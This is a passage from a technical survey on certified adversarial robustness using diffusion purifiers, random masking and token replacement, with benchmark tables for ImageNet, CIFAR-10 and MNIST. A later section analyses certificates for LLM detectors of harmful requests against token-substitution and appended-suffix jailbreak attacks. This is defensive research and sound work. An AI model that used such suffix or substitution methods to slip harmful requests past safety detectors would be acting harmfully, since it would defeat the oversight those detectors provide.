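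DensePure keeps the random reverse process but adds an inner vote, which raises p_A as described in the previous section. For each noisy copy, Xiao and colleagues run a ten-step reverse process 40 times, classify the 40 images and count the majority class as a single vote. Their ImageNet results also fit the explanation based on randomness, since more reverse steps lowered certified accuracy without the inner vote but raised it when the vote was used. The benefit of extra inner votes had almost levelled off at 40.

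*Consistency Purification* (2024) uses a consistency model to try to produce a sharp image in a single run of the network. The model is trained to map a noisy image directly to the end point of a deterministic reverse process. The paper illustrates the difference from one-step denoising with a one-dimensional dataset containing only the values 1 and −1. Given a noisy value of 0.5 at σ = 1, one-step denoising returns the mean of the possible clean values, about 0.46, whereas the consistency model returns 1.

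However, a classifier that decides by sign assigns 0.46 and 1 to the same class, so p_A is the same for both purifiers in this example. Returning a realistic image helps only if the classifier is unreliable on the blurry images in between, as real classifiers often are.

A consistency model may also return a realistic image of the wrong thing. The paper therefore fine-tunes the model to keep the purified image close to the clean one in LPIPS, a distance based on a neural network's features that approximates how similar two images look. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, this reduced the FID, which measures how much a set of images differs statistically from real ones, from 60.3 to 20.5. Fine-tuning with the l2 distance instead raised it to 102.1. At σ = 1.0, the LPIPS version barely helped, reducing the FID from 350.3 to 338.1. The paper reports an average gain of 5% over one-step diffusion denoising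 with the same number of network runs per noisy copy.

### Adapting the classifier to purified images

Even a good purifier leaves errors that the classifier never saw in training. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* writes the one-step output as

x + σ(ξ − ξ̂)

where ξ is the noise actually added and ξ̂ is the network's prediction of it. If the prediction is off by 0.2 per value and σ = 0.5, the purified CIFAR-10 image is about 5.5 away from the original in l2. The name covariate shift refers to this difference between the images the classifier trained on and those it now receives. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between clean and purified versions grew steadily with σ, both in l2 and in LPIPS.

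The simplest remedy is to fine-tune the classifier on purified images, as Carlini and colleagues did for CIFAR-10. They added random noise to each training image, purified it and trained the classifier on the result with the correct label. For a Wide-ResNet, this raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 26.1% to 36.4%.

The 2025 covariate-shift paper makes this training harder by adjusting the noise added to each image. It computes how each noise value affects the classifier's loss, shifts each value slightly in the direction that increases the loss, and trains the classifier on the purified version of the resulting image. Certification still uses ordinary Gaussian noise. On MNIST, shifting the noise twice per image instead of once lowered certified accuracy from 95.4% to 94.6% at radius 0.25 but raised it from 90.4% to 92.0% at radius 1.25.

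In DiffSmooth, Zhang and colleagues add a second round of Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ′ ≤ σ, after purification so that they can use existing classifiers trained on noisy images. These classifiers perform poorly on purified images, which lack the noise they were trained on. The method makes 21 noisy copies of each purified image, averages the classifier's scores over them and counts the class with the highest average as one vote towards p_A. Because the second noise is added after the first, it is post-processing and does not reduce the certified radius.

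DiffSmooth's certified accuracy depends on both the purifier and the second noise. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the best certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 48.2% for DiffSmooth, but 29.6% when the noise-trained classifiers received the purified images without the second noise. Without the purifier, adding a second noise of 0.25 to copies that already had noise of 0.5 reduced certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 45.2% to 23.8%.

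### Results on ImageNet

The next table gives certified accuracy in percent at five l2 radii. Each entry is the best result at that radius among σ values of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, but the BEiT-v2 rows use only 0.5 and 1.0. BEiT large is a transformer with 305 million parameters, trained with extra data from a larger version of ImageNet. BEiT-v2 base has 87 million parameters. "Runs" is the number of times the denoising network runs for each noisy copy.

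| Pipeline | Classifier | Runs | Test images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier, trained on noise | ResNet-50 | 0 | 500 | 48.6 | 37.0 | 25.4 | 18.4 | 10.4 |
| One-step diffusion | ResNet-50 | 1 | 500 | 49.0 | 33.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 8.0 |
| DiffSmooth | ResNet-50 | 1 | 500 | 59.2 | 48.2 | 39.6 | 31.0 | 22.4 |
| No purifier, trained on noise | BEiT large | 0 | 500 | 70.2 | 51.8 | 38.4 | 32.0 | 17.0 |
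| One-step diffusion, original | BEiT large | 1 | 1,000 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| One-step diffusion, DensePure's rerun | BEiT large | 1 | 500 | 74.0 | 59.8 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 19.0 |
| DensePure | BEiT large | 400 | 500 | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 25.8 |
| DiffSmooth | BEiT large | 1 | 500 | 77.2 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 24.8 |
| One-step diffusion | BEiT-v2 base | 1 | 100 | 62 | 54 | 40 | 30 | 13 |
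| Fine-tuned on random noise | BEiT-v2 base | 1 | 100 | 68 | 59 | 49 | 39 | 22 |
| Fine-tuned on misleading noise | BEiT-v2 base | 1 | 100 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

DensePure's results are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests that it was tested on 500 images. Carlini and colleagues, DiffSmooth and the covariate-shift paper all used 10,000 noisy copies per image, and DensePure adopted Carlini and colleagues' experimental settings.

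DensePure has the highest certified accuracy at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0. Fine-tuning on misleading noise leads at 1.5 and 3.0, but its 1.4-point lead at radius 1.5 is too small to be meaningful with only 100 test images. The covariate-shift paper claims the best results at all radii, but its comparison omits DensePure and DiffSmooth.

The paper also reports an average certified radius of 1.367 at σ = 0.5, with misclassified images counted as zero. But with 10,000 copies no radius can exceed 1.60, and only 79% of the images were classified correctly, so the average cannot exceed 1.26. The published figure probably averages only over correctly classified images.

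When Xiao and colleagues reran one-step diffusion with the same diffusion model and classifier as its inventors, they obtained much better results. At radius 1.5, the difference is 8.9 points, more than three times the standard error expected from different test images, so something else in the set-up probably differed. The fairest measure of DensePure's benefit is therefore its gain over this rerun, which is 7.6 points at radius 1.5, rather than its 16.5-point gain over the original result.

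DiffSmooth's reported gain also calls for caution. Zhang and colleagues say it improves certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 36.0% to 53.0%, but their results table gives 38.4% for the best earlier system with the same classifier.

As with the ImageNet results in the first section, each row combines models with different σ. With σ fixed at 0.5, the original one-step system certifies 67.8%, 54.3% and 38.1% of images at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and none at 2.0. DiffSmooth also chooses the best σ′ for each radius on the test images, which slightly favours it. The multiscale method covers all the radii with one system but certifies fewer images at small radii (see the previous section).

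### Results on CIFAR-10

The ViT has 87 million parameters and the Wide-ResNet 36 million. "Extra data" means that the classifier also trained on images from outside CIFAR-10.

| Pipeline | Classifier | Test images | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step diffusion | Wide-ResNet | 10,000 | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Fine-tuned on random noise | Wide-ResNet | 10,000 | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
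| One-step diffusion | ViT, extra data | 10,000 | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Fine-tuned on random noise | ViT, extra data | 10,000 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |
| DensePure | ViT, extra data | 500 | 76.6 | 64.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
| DiffSmooth | ResNet-110 | 500 | 72.0 | 62.8 | 51.2 | 41.2 |
| DiffSmooth | ResNet-110, extra data | 500 | 76.2 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 43.6 |
| One-step diffusion | ResNet-110 | 500 | 61.4 | 45.2 | 30.6 | 23.0 |
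| Fine-tuned on random noise | ResNet-110 | 500 | 69.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Fine-tuned on misleading noise | ResNet-110 | 500 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |

Carlini and colleagues and DiffSmooth used 100,000 noisy copies per image, while the last three rows used 10,000. This puts those rows at a slight disadvantage, because fewer copies give a looser lower bound on p_A. The best result in those rows at radius 1.0 is three points above DiffSmooth with extra data, which is about one standard error for the difference between two independent sets of 500 images.

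The best method depends on the radius, with the fine-tuned ViT leading at 0.25 and DiffSmooth with extra data leading at 0.75. Purification can also lower certified accuracy on simple images. On MNIST at radius 0.25, SmoothMix, which trains a classifier for smoothing without a purifier, certifies 99.0% of images, compared with 95.4% for the best purified system in the covariate-shift paper. At radius 1.25, the purified system leads by 92.0% to 88.3%.

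### Where the improvements came from

With a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 14% with the trained denoisers of Salman and colleagues to 33.0% with one-step diffusion. Replacing the ResNet-50 with BEiT large raised it to 54.3%, so the larger classifier and its extra data contributed about as much as the better denoiser.

Carlini and colleagues report a gain of 14 percentage points over earlier methods at radius 0.5, from 57.0% to 71.1%, but the earlier systems mostly used much smaller classifiers. With a ResNet-50, one-step diffusion reaches only 49.0%. Without a purifier, BEiT large trained on noisy images reaches 70.2% at radius 0.5 and slightly exceeds one-step diffusion at radius 1.5. The practical advantage of the diffusion model is that it makes this training unnecessary.

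Fine-tuning the classifier greatly improves certified accuracy even when the denoiser stays the same. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning the Wide-ResNet raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 63.8%, slightly above the unmodified ViT, which used extra data and has more than twice as many parameters. On ImageNet at radius 1.0, fine-tuning BEiT-v2 base with random noise raised certified accuracy by five percentage points, and using misleading noise raised it by another five.

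DensePure is the clearest example of improving certified accuracy through extra computation alone, since it changes neither the diffusion model nor the classifier. The gain is larger when the classifier is weaker. On ImageNet, at σ = 0.25 and radius 0.25, it raised certified accuracy from 67% to 72% with a Wide-ResNet and from 76% to 78% with BEiT large.

DiffSmooth's gain comes from purifying the image, using a classifier trained on noisy images and running that classifier 21 times per purified copy. Zhang and colleagues also tested it with the total number of classifier runs fixed at 10,000, the same as for one-step diffusion. With BEiT large, DiffSmooth still certified 59.6% to 60.6% of images at radius 1.0, compared with 54.3% for one-step diffusion. Its lead was smaller at radius 1.5, where it certified 40.1% to 40.3%, compared with 38.1%.

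Much of this loss at radius 1.5 comes from the small number of samples. Each purified image takes five classifier runs, so the limit of 10,000 runs allows only 2,000 noisy copies. Even if all of them receive the same label, the radius at σ = 0.5 cannot exceed 1.35. The certificates at 1.5 therefore have to come from σ = 1.0, where the added noise makes the images harder to recognise.

### Computing time

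Purification takes nearly all the computing time on ImageNet when each purified copy is classified once. Zhang and colleagues measured 553 seconds to purify 10,000 noisy copies of one image in a single step on an RTX A6000 graphics card, and 11 seconds to classify them with a ResNet-50. Classifying each purified copy 21 times instead of once raised the total by 38%, from 564 to 776 seconds. When both methods are limited to 10,000 classifier runs, DiffSmooth therefore uses much less computing time than one-step diffusion, because it purifies at most a fifth as many copies.

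Carlini and colleagues report that denoising and classifying with BEiT large takes 1.5 seconds per image on a faster A100 card, at a batch size of 32. If that is the time for a whole batch, 10,000 copies take about eight minutes, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' measurement. If it is the time for each copy, the 10,000 copies take more than four hours.

DensePure runs the denoising network 400 times for every noisy copy. At the speed Zhang and colleagues measured, purifying 10,000 copies would take about 61 hours for one image, or three and a half years for 500 images on a single GPU. Xiao and colleagues suggest a faster setting with ten votes and two steps, which would take about three hours per image. Guided purifiers such as the one by Shpilevskiy and colleagues also need many network runs per copy.

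Certification is much faster on CIFAR-10 because the images and the diffusion model are smaller. Carlini and colleagues' system processes 825 images per second on an A100, so 100,000 noisy copies of an image take about two minutes. Certifying all 10,000 test images at one noise level takes about 14 days on one A100, which helps explain why most of the other results come from 500 images.

Fine-tuning adds computation once, during training, and doesn't make certification slower. On ImageNet, each training image must pass through the 552-million-parameter diffusion model. Searching for misleading noise also requires a gradient through that model at every training step, so the covariate-shift paper makes only one shift per image on ImageNet.

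## Random masking and replacement for l0 budgets

Gaussian noise gives weak protection against an attacker who changes a few values completely, and a system cannot add it to words. In both cases, the system can hide parts of the input instead. It makes many copies of the input, masks each coordinate of each copy with probability β, fills the gaps with the purifier, classifies the results and counts the votes. A copy contains no trace of the attack if its masks cover everything the attacker changed.

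The purifier may be a language model that predicts missing words or an image model that fills in missing pixels, but its only input must be the masked copy. Filling and classifying are then post-processing, as with Gaussian noise, so the certificate holds however poor the purifier is. If the purifier also had access to the unmasked text, it might restore the attacker's word. The system must also choose the mask positions independently of the content, since otherwise an attack could influence which words are hidden.

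### The masking certificate

Let p_A be the probability that the classifier assigns the leading class to a masked copy of x after the masked positions are filled. An attacker changes e tokens of x to produce a text x′ of the same length. We mask the same randomly chosen positions in both texts.

With probability β^e, the masks cover all e changed tokens. The two masked copies are then identical, so the purifier and the classifier treat them alike. In the remaining cases, at least one changed token is visible. At worst, the copy of x always receives the leading class in those cases and the copy of x′ never does. The score of the leading class, which is its share of the vote, therefore satisfies

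score at x′ ≥ p_A − (1 − β^e)

Take β = 0.9 and p_A = 0.99. Masks cover six changed tokens with probability 0.531, so the score stays at or above 0.99 − 0.469 = 0.521 and the leading class keeps its majority. For seven tokens the bound is 0.468, so the certified radius is 6. For a general threshold τ, the radius is

ln(1 − p_A + τ) / ln β, rounded down

Even a perfect pipeline, with p_A = 1, would still have a radius of 6 at β = 0.9, because the masks cover any given set of seven tokens less than half the time. More masking raises the maximum radius to 13 tokens at β = 0.95 and 68 at β = 0.99, but this only helps if the pipeline can still classify the input correctly from the remaining tokens.

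### Keeping a fixed number of pixels

Levine and Feizi keep exactly k of an image's d pixels, chosen at random. The probability that none of the e changed pixels is among them is

C(d − e, k) / C(d, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This takes the place of β^e, and the rest of the proof is the same. With 45 of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, eight changed pixels all stay hidden with probability 0.622. Independent masks at the same average rate give 0.623. An image therefore has a radius of at least 8 if p_A is above 0.878.

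If the votes are spread over many classes, a second version of the certificate can certify a larger l0 budget. It requires the leading class to stay ahead of the runner-up even if the leading class's probability falls by 1 − C(d − e, k)/C(d, k) and the runner-up's rises by the same amount. But this version needs bounds on every class's probability that hold simultaneously, which makes each bound looser.

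Levine and Feizi train the classifier on masked images, without a separate purifier. The input has to show which pixels are missing, so they encode a brightness s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a missing pixel as (0, 0), which no real brightness produces. Marking missing pixels with the dataset's average grey worked almost as well, lowering the median radius on MNIST from 8 to 7 and leaving it at 7 on CIFAR-10.

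On MNIST, the median radius rose from 3 pixels at k = 20 to 8 at k = 45, then fell to 4 at k = 100, while accuracy rose throughout, from 90.3% to 98.8%. On CIFAR-10, the median was 7 pixels at k = 75, with an accuracy of 78.3%. Hammoudeh and Lowd's comparison, described earlier, reports 10 pixels for random masking on both datasets.

The next table shows the results for 400 ImageNet images of 50,176 pixels each. The last column gives the ceiling, found by setting p_A = 1 in the formula.

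| Pixels kept | Accuracy | Median radius, all images | Median radius, correctly classified images | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52.8% | 0 | 63 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 61.0% | 16 | 33 | 34 |
| 2,000 | 62.5% | 11 | 16 | 17 |

When the system classifies an image correctly, the image's radius is usually close to the ceiling, so a better purifier would add little to it. A better purifier could help by making more images recognisable, or by keeping them recognisable with fewer pixels.

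### Refilling masked text

In *MaskPure*, Gietz and Kalita (2024) apply this scheme to text using a purifier. Their system makes many copies of the input, masks a fixed share of the words in each, fills the gaps with the language model BERT, classifies each result with a second BERT model and takes a vote. They fine-tune the filling model on text from the same dataset so that its output resembles ordinary inputs.

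Their theorem refines the masking bound. Let Δ be the probability that at least one changed word stays visible, and let c be the probability that a copy of the clean text receives the right class given that one of those positions is visible. Then

score at x′ ≥ p_A − c·Δ

This bound is valid, and it is better than the earlier one whenever c is below 1. The proof assumes a deterministic filling model, but it also works for a random one, because two identical masked texts have the same distribution of fillings. More importantly, the proof assumes that x and x′ have the same number of tokens, so the guarantee covers only substitutions, as with the other l0 certificates.

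The certificate is no longer valid when Gietz and Kalita replace c with an estimate of p_A. The attacker chooses which words to change, and the classifier is right more often than average on copies that show the most informative words, so c can be larger than p_A. Suppose a text has one key word and the system masks 60% of the words. The classifier is always right when the key word is visible and right 75% of the time when it is hidden, so p_A = 0.4 + 0.45 = 0.85. The approximate bound for one changed word is 0.85 − 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.51, which certifies the text. But an attacker who replaces the key word can make the classifier wrong on every copy that shows it. The score then falls to 0.45, and with two classes the prediction changes. Setting c = 1 makes the certificate valid again and gives the same bound as Levine and Feizi.

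The published radii do not follow even from the approximate formula. On AG News, a dataset of short news items on four topics, Gietz and Kalita report a median radius of 1 word with 10% of the words masked. At that rate, a changed word is visible in about 90% of copies, so the bound for a perfect classifier is 0.1, below the required 0.5. Certifying one word requires a masking rate above 50%, and certifying two requires a rate above 70%. They also report a radius of 1 at rates of 30%, 40% and 50%, and a radius of 2 at 60% and 70%. All of these radii would be possible if each were one lower.

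Masking certificates have also spread beyond classification. *RobustMask* (2025) applies them to ranking models, which order documents by their relevance to a query.

### Replacement instead of masking

A system can also replace coordinates at random and have the purifier infer which ones are unchanged. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) gives the first tight l0 certificate for this noise. Each coordinate keeps its value with probability 1 − β and takes each of the other V − 1 possible values with probability α = β/(V − 1).

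*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents the same calculation as a knapsack problem. Every possible randomized copy is an item. Its weight is the probability of generating it from x, and its value is the probability of generating it from x′. The goal is to pack a total weight of p_A with the smallest total value, which is the lowest score that the leading class can have at x′. Because items can be split, a greedy method solves the problem. It sorts the items by the ratio of value to weight and packs them from the lowest ratio upward until the total weight reaches p_A. With Gaussian noise, this procedure selects the half-space H from the earlier proof.

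For a small example, take a vocabulary of five words and β = 0.4, so that α = 0.1. The attacker changes one word.

| The randomized copy shows | Probability from x | Probability from x′ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| the original word | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1/6 |
| one of the three other words | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| the attacker's word | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 |

Suppose p_A = 0.95. The first two rows together have a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.4. The remaining 0.05 of weight must come from the third row, which adds 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 to the value. The score at x′ is therefore at least 0.7. Masking with the same β and p_A guarantees only 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35.

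Replacement does better because the attacker's word sometimes appears in copies of x by chance. A pipeline with p_A = 0.95 must assign the leading class to at least half of those copies. Under masking, copies of x never contain the attacker's word, so p_A does not measure how the pipeline handles it. If p_A were exactly 1, replacement would certify every possible text, since random replacement can turn x into any text.

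With e changed tokens there are V^e ways to fill the changed positions, but most of them share the same ratio. Let i be the number of changed positions at which the copy differs from x, and j the number at which it differs from x′. All copies with the same i and j have the ratio (α/(1 − β))^(j − i), and their total weight is

C(e, i) · C(i, e − j) · (V − 2)^(i + j − e) · α^i · (1 − β)^(e − i)

For six changed tokens, this leaves 28 groups to sort. The unchanged positions drop out because they contribute the same factor to weight and value. Lee and colleagues point out that because the result depends on e but not on which tokens changed, a certifier can compute the required p_A once for each radius and use it for every input.

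### When the bound is tight

The greedy solution describes an actual classifier that assigns the leading class to every copy packed in full, to no copy left out, and with some probability to copies in the last group. This classifier has the observed p_A at x and exactly the guaranteed score at x′. Therefore, no larger bound can follow from p_A alone, so the certificate is black-box tight.

Lee and colleagues note that the resulting radius is tight for two classes. With more classes, using the runner-up's probability could give a larger radius, as with Gaussian noise. Knowing more about the classifier can also help. Lee and colleagues obtain larger radii for decision trees this way.

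Chen and colleagues show that the bound can improve if the classifier gives each randomized copy a definite yes or no. The certifier then can't split items, so the task becomes a 0–1 knapsack problem. Solving it exactly can take exponential time, and none of their reported certificates uses an exact solution. The improved bound also wouldn't apply to a purifier that draws its output at random, since the same randomized copy can then receive different answers.

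### Equal scores and unequal pipelines

At the same p_A and β, replacement certifies at least as many changes as masking if β ≤ 1 − 1/V. Chen and colleagues prove this by converting masked copies into replaced ones without using the original text. They fill each mask with a word drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary. They keep each visible word with probability 1 − α/(1 − β) and otherwise replace it with a word drawn the same way. The result has exactly the distribution of random replacement, so a pipeline that uses replacement is a masking pipeline with an extra post-processing step, and every masking certificate also applies to it.

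Replacement's advantage over masking nearly disappears for a large vocabulary. With 50,257 tokens and β = 0.1, a given wrong token appears by chance at a given position only twice in a million copies. Chen and colleagues compared the two certificates at six values of p_A for each of β = 0.1 and β = 0.25, and the radii differed in one of the 12 cases. At β = 0.25 and p_A = 0.93754, the radius was 2 tokens for replacement and 1 for masking, which needs a p_A of 0.937546 to reach 2.

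In practice, masking often gives the larger radius because it achieves a higher p_A. A masked image shows which pixels are missing, whereas random replacement mixes false pixels with genuine ones. Levine and Feizi calculated how much information each method preserves about an ImageNet-sized image, assuming for simplicity that all images are equally likely. Masking that kept 9.6% of the values preserved about 116,000 bits, while replacement that kept 10% preserved about 51,000. Their median certified radius on MNIST was 8 pixels, compared with 4 for Lee and colleagues. On ImageNet it was 16 whole pixels, compared with a single colour channel of one pixel.

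The difference between masking and replacement also affects a purifier. It only has to fill the gaps in masked text with words that fit, but in replaced text it has to weigh how plausible each word is against the chance that the noise put it there, and it may discard a rare but genuine word.

### Certificates for a detector of harmful requests

Chen and colleagues certify safety detectors, which are language models instructed to judge whether a user's request is harmful. The system makes many copies of the request and randomly masks or replaces tokens in each one. A discrete diffusion model, which is a language model trained to reverse this masking or replacement, then restores each copy. The detector labels each restored copy safe or unsafe, and the system flags the request if the share of unsafe labels reaches a threshold τ. A certified radius of 2 for a harmful request means that substituting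 up to two of its tokens cannot bring this share below τ.

They tested 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with β = 0.1 and τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. For each request they drew a million randomized copies and used a 99% lower confidence bound on p_A. These are the average certified radii:

| Noise | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Annotated limit set by meaning |
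|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking (tokens) | 2.00 | 1.82 | 1.92 | 1.00 | 2.12 |
| Replacement (tokens) | 2.02 | 1.54 | 1.86 | 1.02 | 2.12 |
| Replacement (characters) | 3.84 | 3.16 | 3.24 | 2.25 | 4.04 |

The last row is for the same method applied to characters, so its radii are not comparable with the others. The certificates cover the detector's flag, not the answer a chatbot would give. Computing all the certificates took about two weeks on eight H800 GPUs.

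The purifier can also lower these radii. In an example from Chen and colleagues, it changed a request to hack into a corporate network into a request to log into the network. This change protects a chatbot that answers the purified text, but it causes a detector to label another copy "safe", which lowers p_A.

### Why the threshold has to be so low

A system that hides only 10% of the tokens usually leaves a changed token visible. One change leaves a guaranteed score of at most 0.1, two changes at most 0.01, and each further change divides the limit by ten again. A threshold of 0.1 therefore requires p_A = 1 to certify even one token, and no finite sample can establish that. Chen and colleagues recomputed the average radii for three of the detectors, Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-4o, at several thresholds:

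| Threshold τ | Mean radius, masking | Mean radius, replacement | Largest possible radius, masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.64 | 1.63 | 4 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.39 | 1.37 | 3 |
| 10⁻³ | 1.15 | 1.11 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The differences between the rows imply that about a quarter of the request–detector pairs had a radius of 4 and most of the others had a radius of 1. With 10,000 copies instead of a million, even a unanimous result cannot certify more than three tokens, and the mean for masking falls to 1.39.

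The threshold is so low that the detector flags a harmless request if about one in 22,000 randomized copies is labeled "unsafe". Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by testing it on ordinary prompts from MTBench, a set of chat questions, and they say that this does not establish the false-alarm rate on harmless requests in general. Running the detector also takes a lot of computation, because an attack within the certified radius may push the score down to the threshold, and the system would then need about 100,000 copies to have a 99% chance of seeing even one unsafe label.

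### What the suffix certificate covers

Many attacks on language models append a string of odd-looking tokens to a request. Chen and colleagues report larger radii for a setting modelled on these attacks, with 6.57 tokens for masking and 6.41 for replacement on Llama-3-8B at β = 0.25. In this setting, the first ten tokens of the request stay fixed. The system appends 20 repetitions of a padding string and randomizes everything after the tenth token, including the rest of the request.

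The certificate covers substitutions of up to about six tokens in that padded region, but not a change to one of the first ten tokens or an appended suffix of any length. A suffix that overwrote 20 padding tokens would exceed the limit with 20 substitutions, and one that made the text longer would not be a substitution attack.

Stronger noise increases the radius here, to 12.35 tokens for masking at β = 0.5. At β = 1 the radius is infinite, because the detector receives only the ten fixed tokens, which the attacker is not allowed to change. Chen and colleagues warn that such a radius is misleading, since a short suffix can change what the request means. When the noise covers the whole request, the radius falls to zero as β approaches 1, because the detector can no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

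### The limit set by meaning

Enough edits change an input's correct class. If x and x′ differ in e tokens and belong to different classes, a classifier that is right about both must have a certified radius smaller than e at x. In text, e can be 1. For example, replacing "good" with "bad" reverses a short film review, so a certified radius of one word around that review would mean that the classifier mislabels either the original or the edited version.

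For harmful requests, Chen and colleagues define K as the smallest number of tokens whose removal leaves nothing harmful. If a request needs both a harmful action and a target, K = 2. Since K edits can make the request harmless, the correct judgement has a radius of at most K − 1. They annotated each of the 50 requests themselves, once, and K − 1 averaged 2.12. The true limit may be lower, because K counts only removals, and replacing "cause" with "prevent" can make a request harmless even when several other words also point to the harm.

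The average radius of 2.02 for GPT-4o is close to the average limit of 2.12, but the averages do not show how the radius compares with the limit for any single request. A detector of harmful requests can exceed the limit if it keeps flagging requests that edits have made harmless. For example, if replacing "hack" with "log" makes a request harmless, a detector with a certified radius of 1 at the original request must also flag the harmless version. A larger radius can therefore mean more provable false alarms.

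The same K limits what masking can certify. If the detector never labels a copy unsafe when all K critical tokens are hidden, then p_A is at most 1 − β^K, and the formula certifies at most K − 1 tokens at any threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, certifying even one token requires β − β^K ≥ 0.5, which no β satisfies unless K is at least 5. The annotated requests have an average K of about 3.1, so an ordinary majority vote could probably certify nothing for most of them. ImageNet photographs have much more redundancy, and Levine and Feizi's classifier could still recognise 61% of them from 2% of their pixels.

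Chen and colleagues tested redundancy by repeating each request up to five times, which raises K in proportion. The average annotated limit rose from 2.12 to 14.60, while the average certified radius with Llama-3-8B, masking and β = 0.25 rose from 1.44 to 6.84 tokens. The ceiling in the masking formula explains this widening gap better than the explanation Chen and colleagues give. With a million samples and this threshold, no request can have a radius above 7 at β = 0.25 or above 4 at β = 0.1, and the measured averages for five repetitions are just below these ceilings, at 6.84 and 3.88. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to noise that removes more of the necessary information as requests get longer, but repetition makes it less likely that every copy of a critical word disappears.

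## What attacks and implementation errors show

A successful attack puts an upper bound on robustness, but a failed attack doesn't prove that a classifier is robust. This matters for diffusion purifiers because they are hard to attack well. They run a large network many times per image, so computing exact gradients takes a lot of memory, and the random noise they add changes the gradient from one run to the next.

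### How the estimates for diffusion purifiers fell

Nie and colleagues originally reported that DiffPure had 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) recommended using exact gradients, averaged over several runs of the purifier, and estimated the accuracy at 46.84%. *ADBM* reported 45.83%, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, which cites all three figures. Hoang and colleagues cite further results from *ADBM*, where DiffPure's accuracy was 42.2% at an l∞ budget of 8/255, 60.8% at an l2 budget of 1 and 44.3% at an l1 budget of 12.

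A stronger attack alone can account for much of this fall. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked the same purifiers with more and more computation in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. The next table gives accuracy in percent on 1,024 images. "Runs" is the number of purifications averaged for each gradient. The l∞ perturbation budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

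| Purifier | No attack | 20 steps, 1 run | 20 steps, 10 runs | 200 steps, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 89.26 | 69.04 | 55.96 | 48.93 |
| Smaller diffusion model, CIFAR-10 | 85.94 | 60.25 | 47.27 | 41.02 |
| Diffusion model, ImageNet | 80.31 | – | 46.92 | 35.31 |

DiffPure's measured robustness was 20 points lower under the strongest attack than under the weakest, although the defence did not change. The strongest attack on ImageNet took about seven days on eight RTX 4090 graphics cards, or 1.3 GPU-hours per image, so an evaluator with less computing time would have reported higher robustness.

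### Whether the attacker may know the noise

Liu and colleagues also gave the attacker the exact noise values that the purifier would use. They tested the smaller CIFAR-10 purifier from the table, with 20 steps and an l∞ budget of 8/255:

| Noise known to the attacker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Noise added before denoising | 45.41% |
| Noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

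The 16.8% robust accuracy was measured on the smaller purifier, so it should be compared with that purifier's earlier 47.27%. By this comparison, letting the attacker know the noise lowers robust accuracy by about 30 points. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* instead presents the 16.8% as the latest step in DiffPure's decline from 70.64%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that diffusion purifiers resist attacks mainly through randomness and remove little of the perturbation. They argue that testing against an attacker who knows the purifier's noise can be realistic, because an attacker might learn the seed of the random number generator. Hoang and colleagues call a purifier effective only if it also withstands such an attacker, though they concede that this setting may be less practical. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* counts only the accuracy under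 known noise as genuine robustness and attributes the rest to gradient masking, where an attack fails because its gradients point in a poor direction.

Randomness can defeat an attack even when the attacker's gradients are perfect, which counts against this view. Suppose a purifier picks one of three noise patterns with equal probability, and each available perturbation works against only one of them. Accuracy is 0% against an attacker who knows the pattern and 67% against one who doesn't, because that attacker succeeds a third of the time. A majority vote over many runs gives the right answer under every perturbation, so its accuracy is 100%.

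Liu and colleagues found some evidence that real purifiers behave this way. They gave the attacker 128 possible sets of noise and computed one perturbation from the average gradient over all of them. This perturbation raised the classifier's loss only moderately, whereas one made for a single known set raised it sharply. The attack used only one step, and its failure does not prove that no perturbation works against most of the 128 sets.

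Hoang and colleagues describe accuracy under known noise as a reliable lower bound on robustness. That would hold for the best possible attack, but a weak attack can overstate accuracy whether or not the attacker knows the noise. Their comparison of 69.08% accuracy for their own purifier with 16.8% for the diffusion model has this problem because it relies on BPDA's approximate gradients. Liu and colleagues call such evaluations potentially unreliable.

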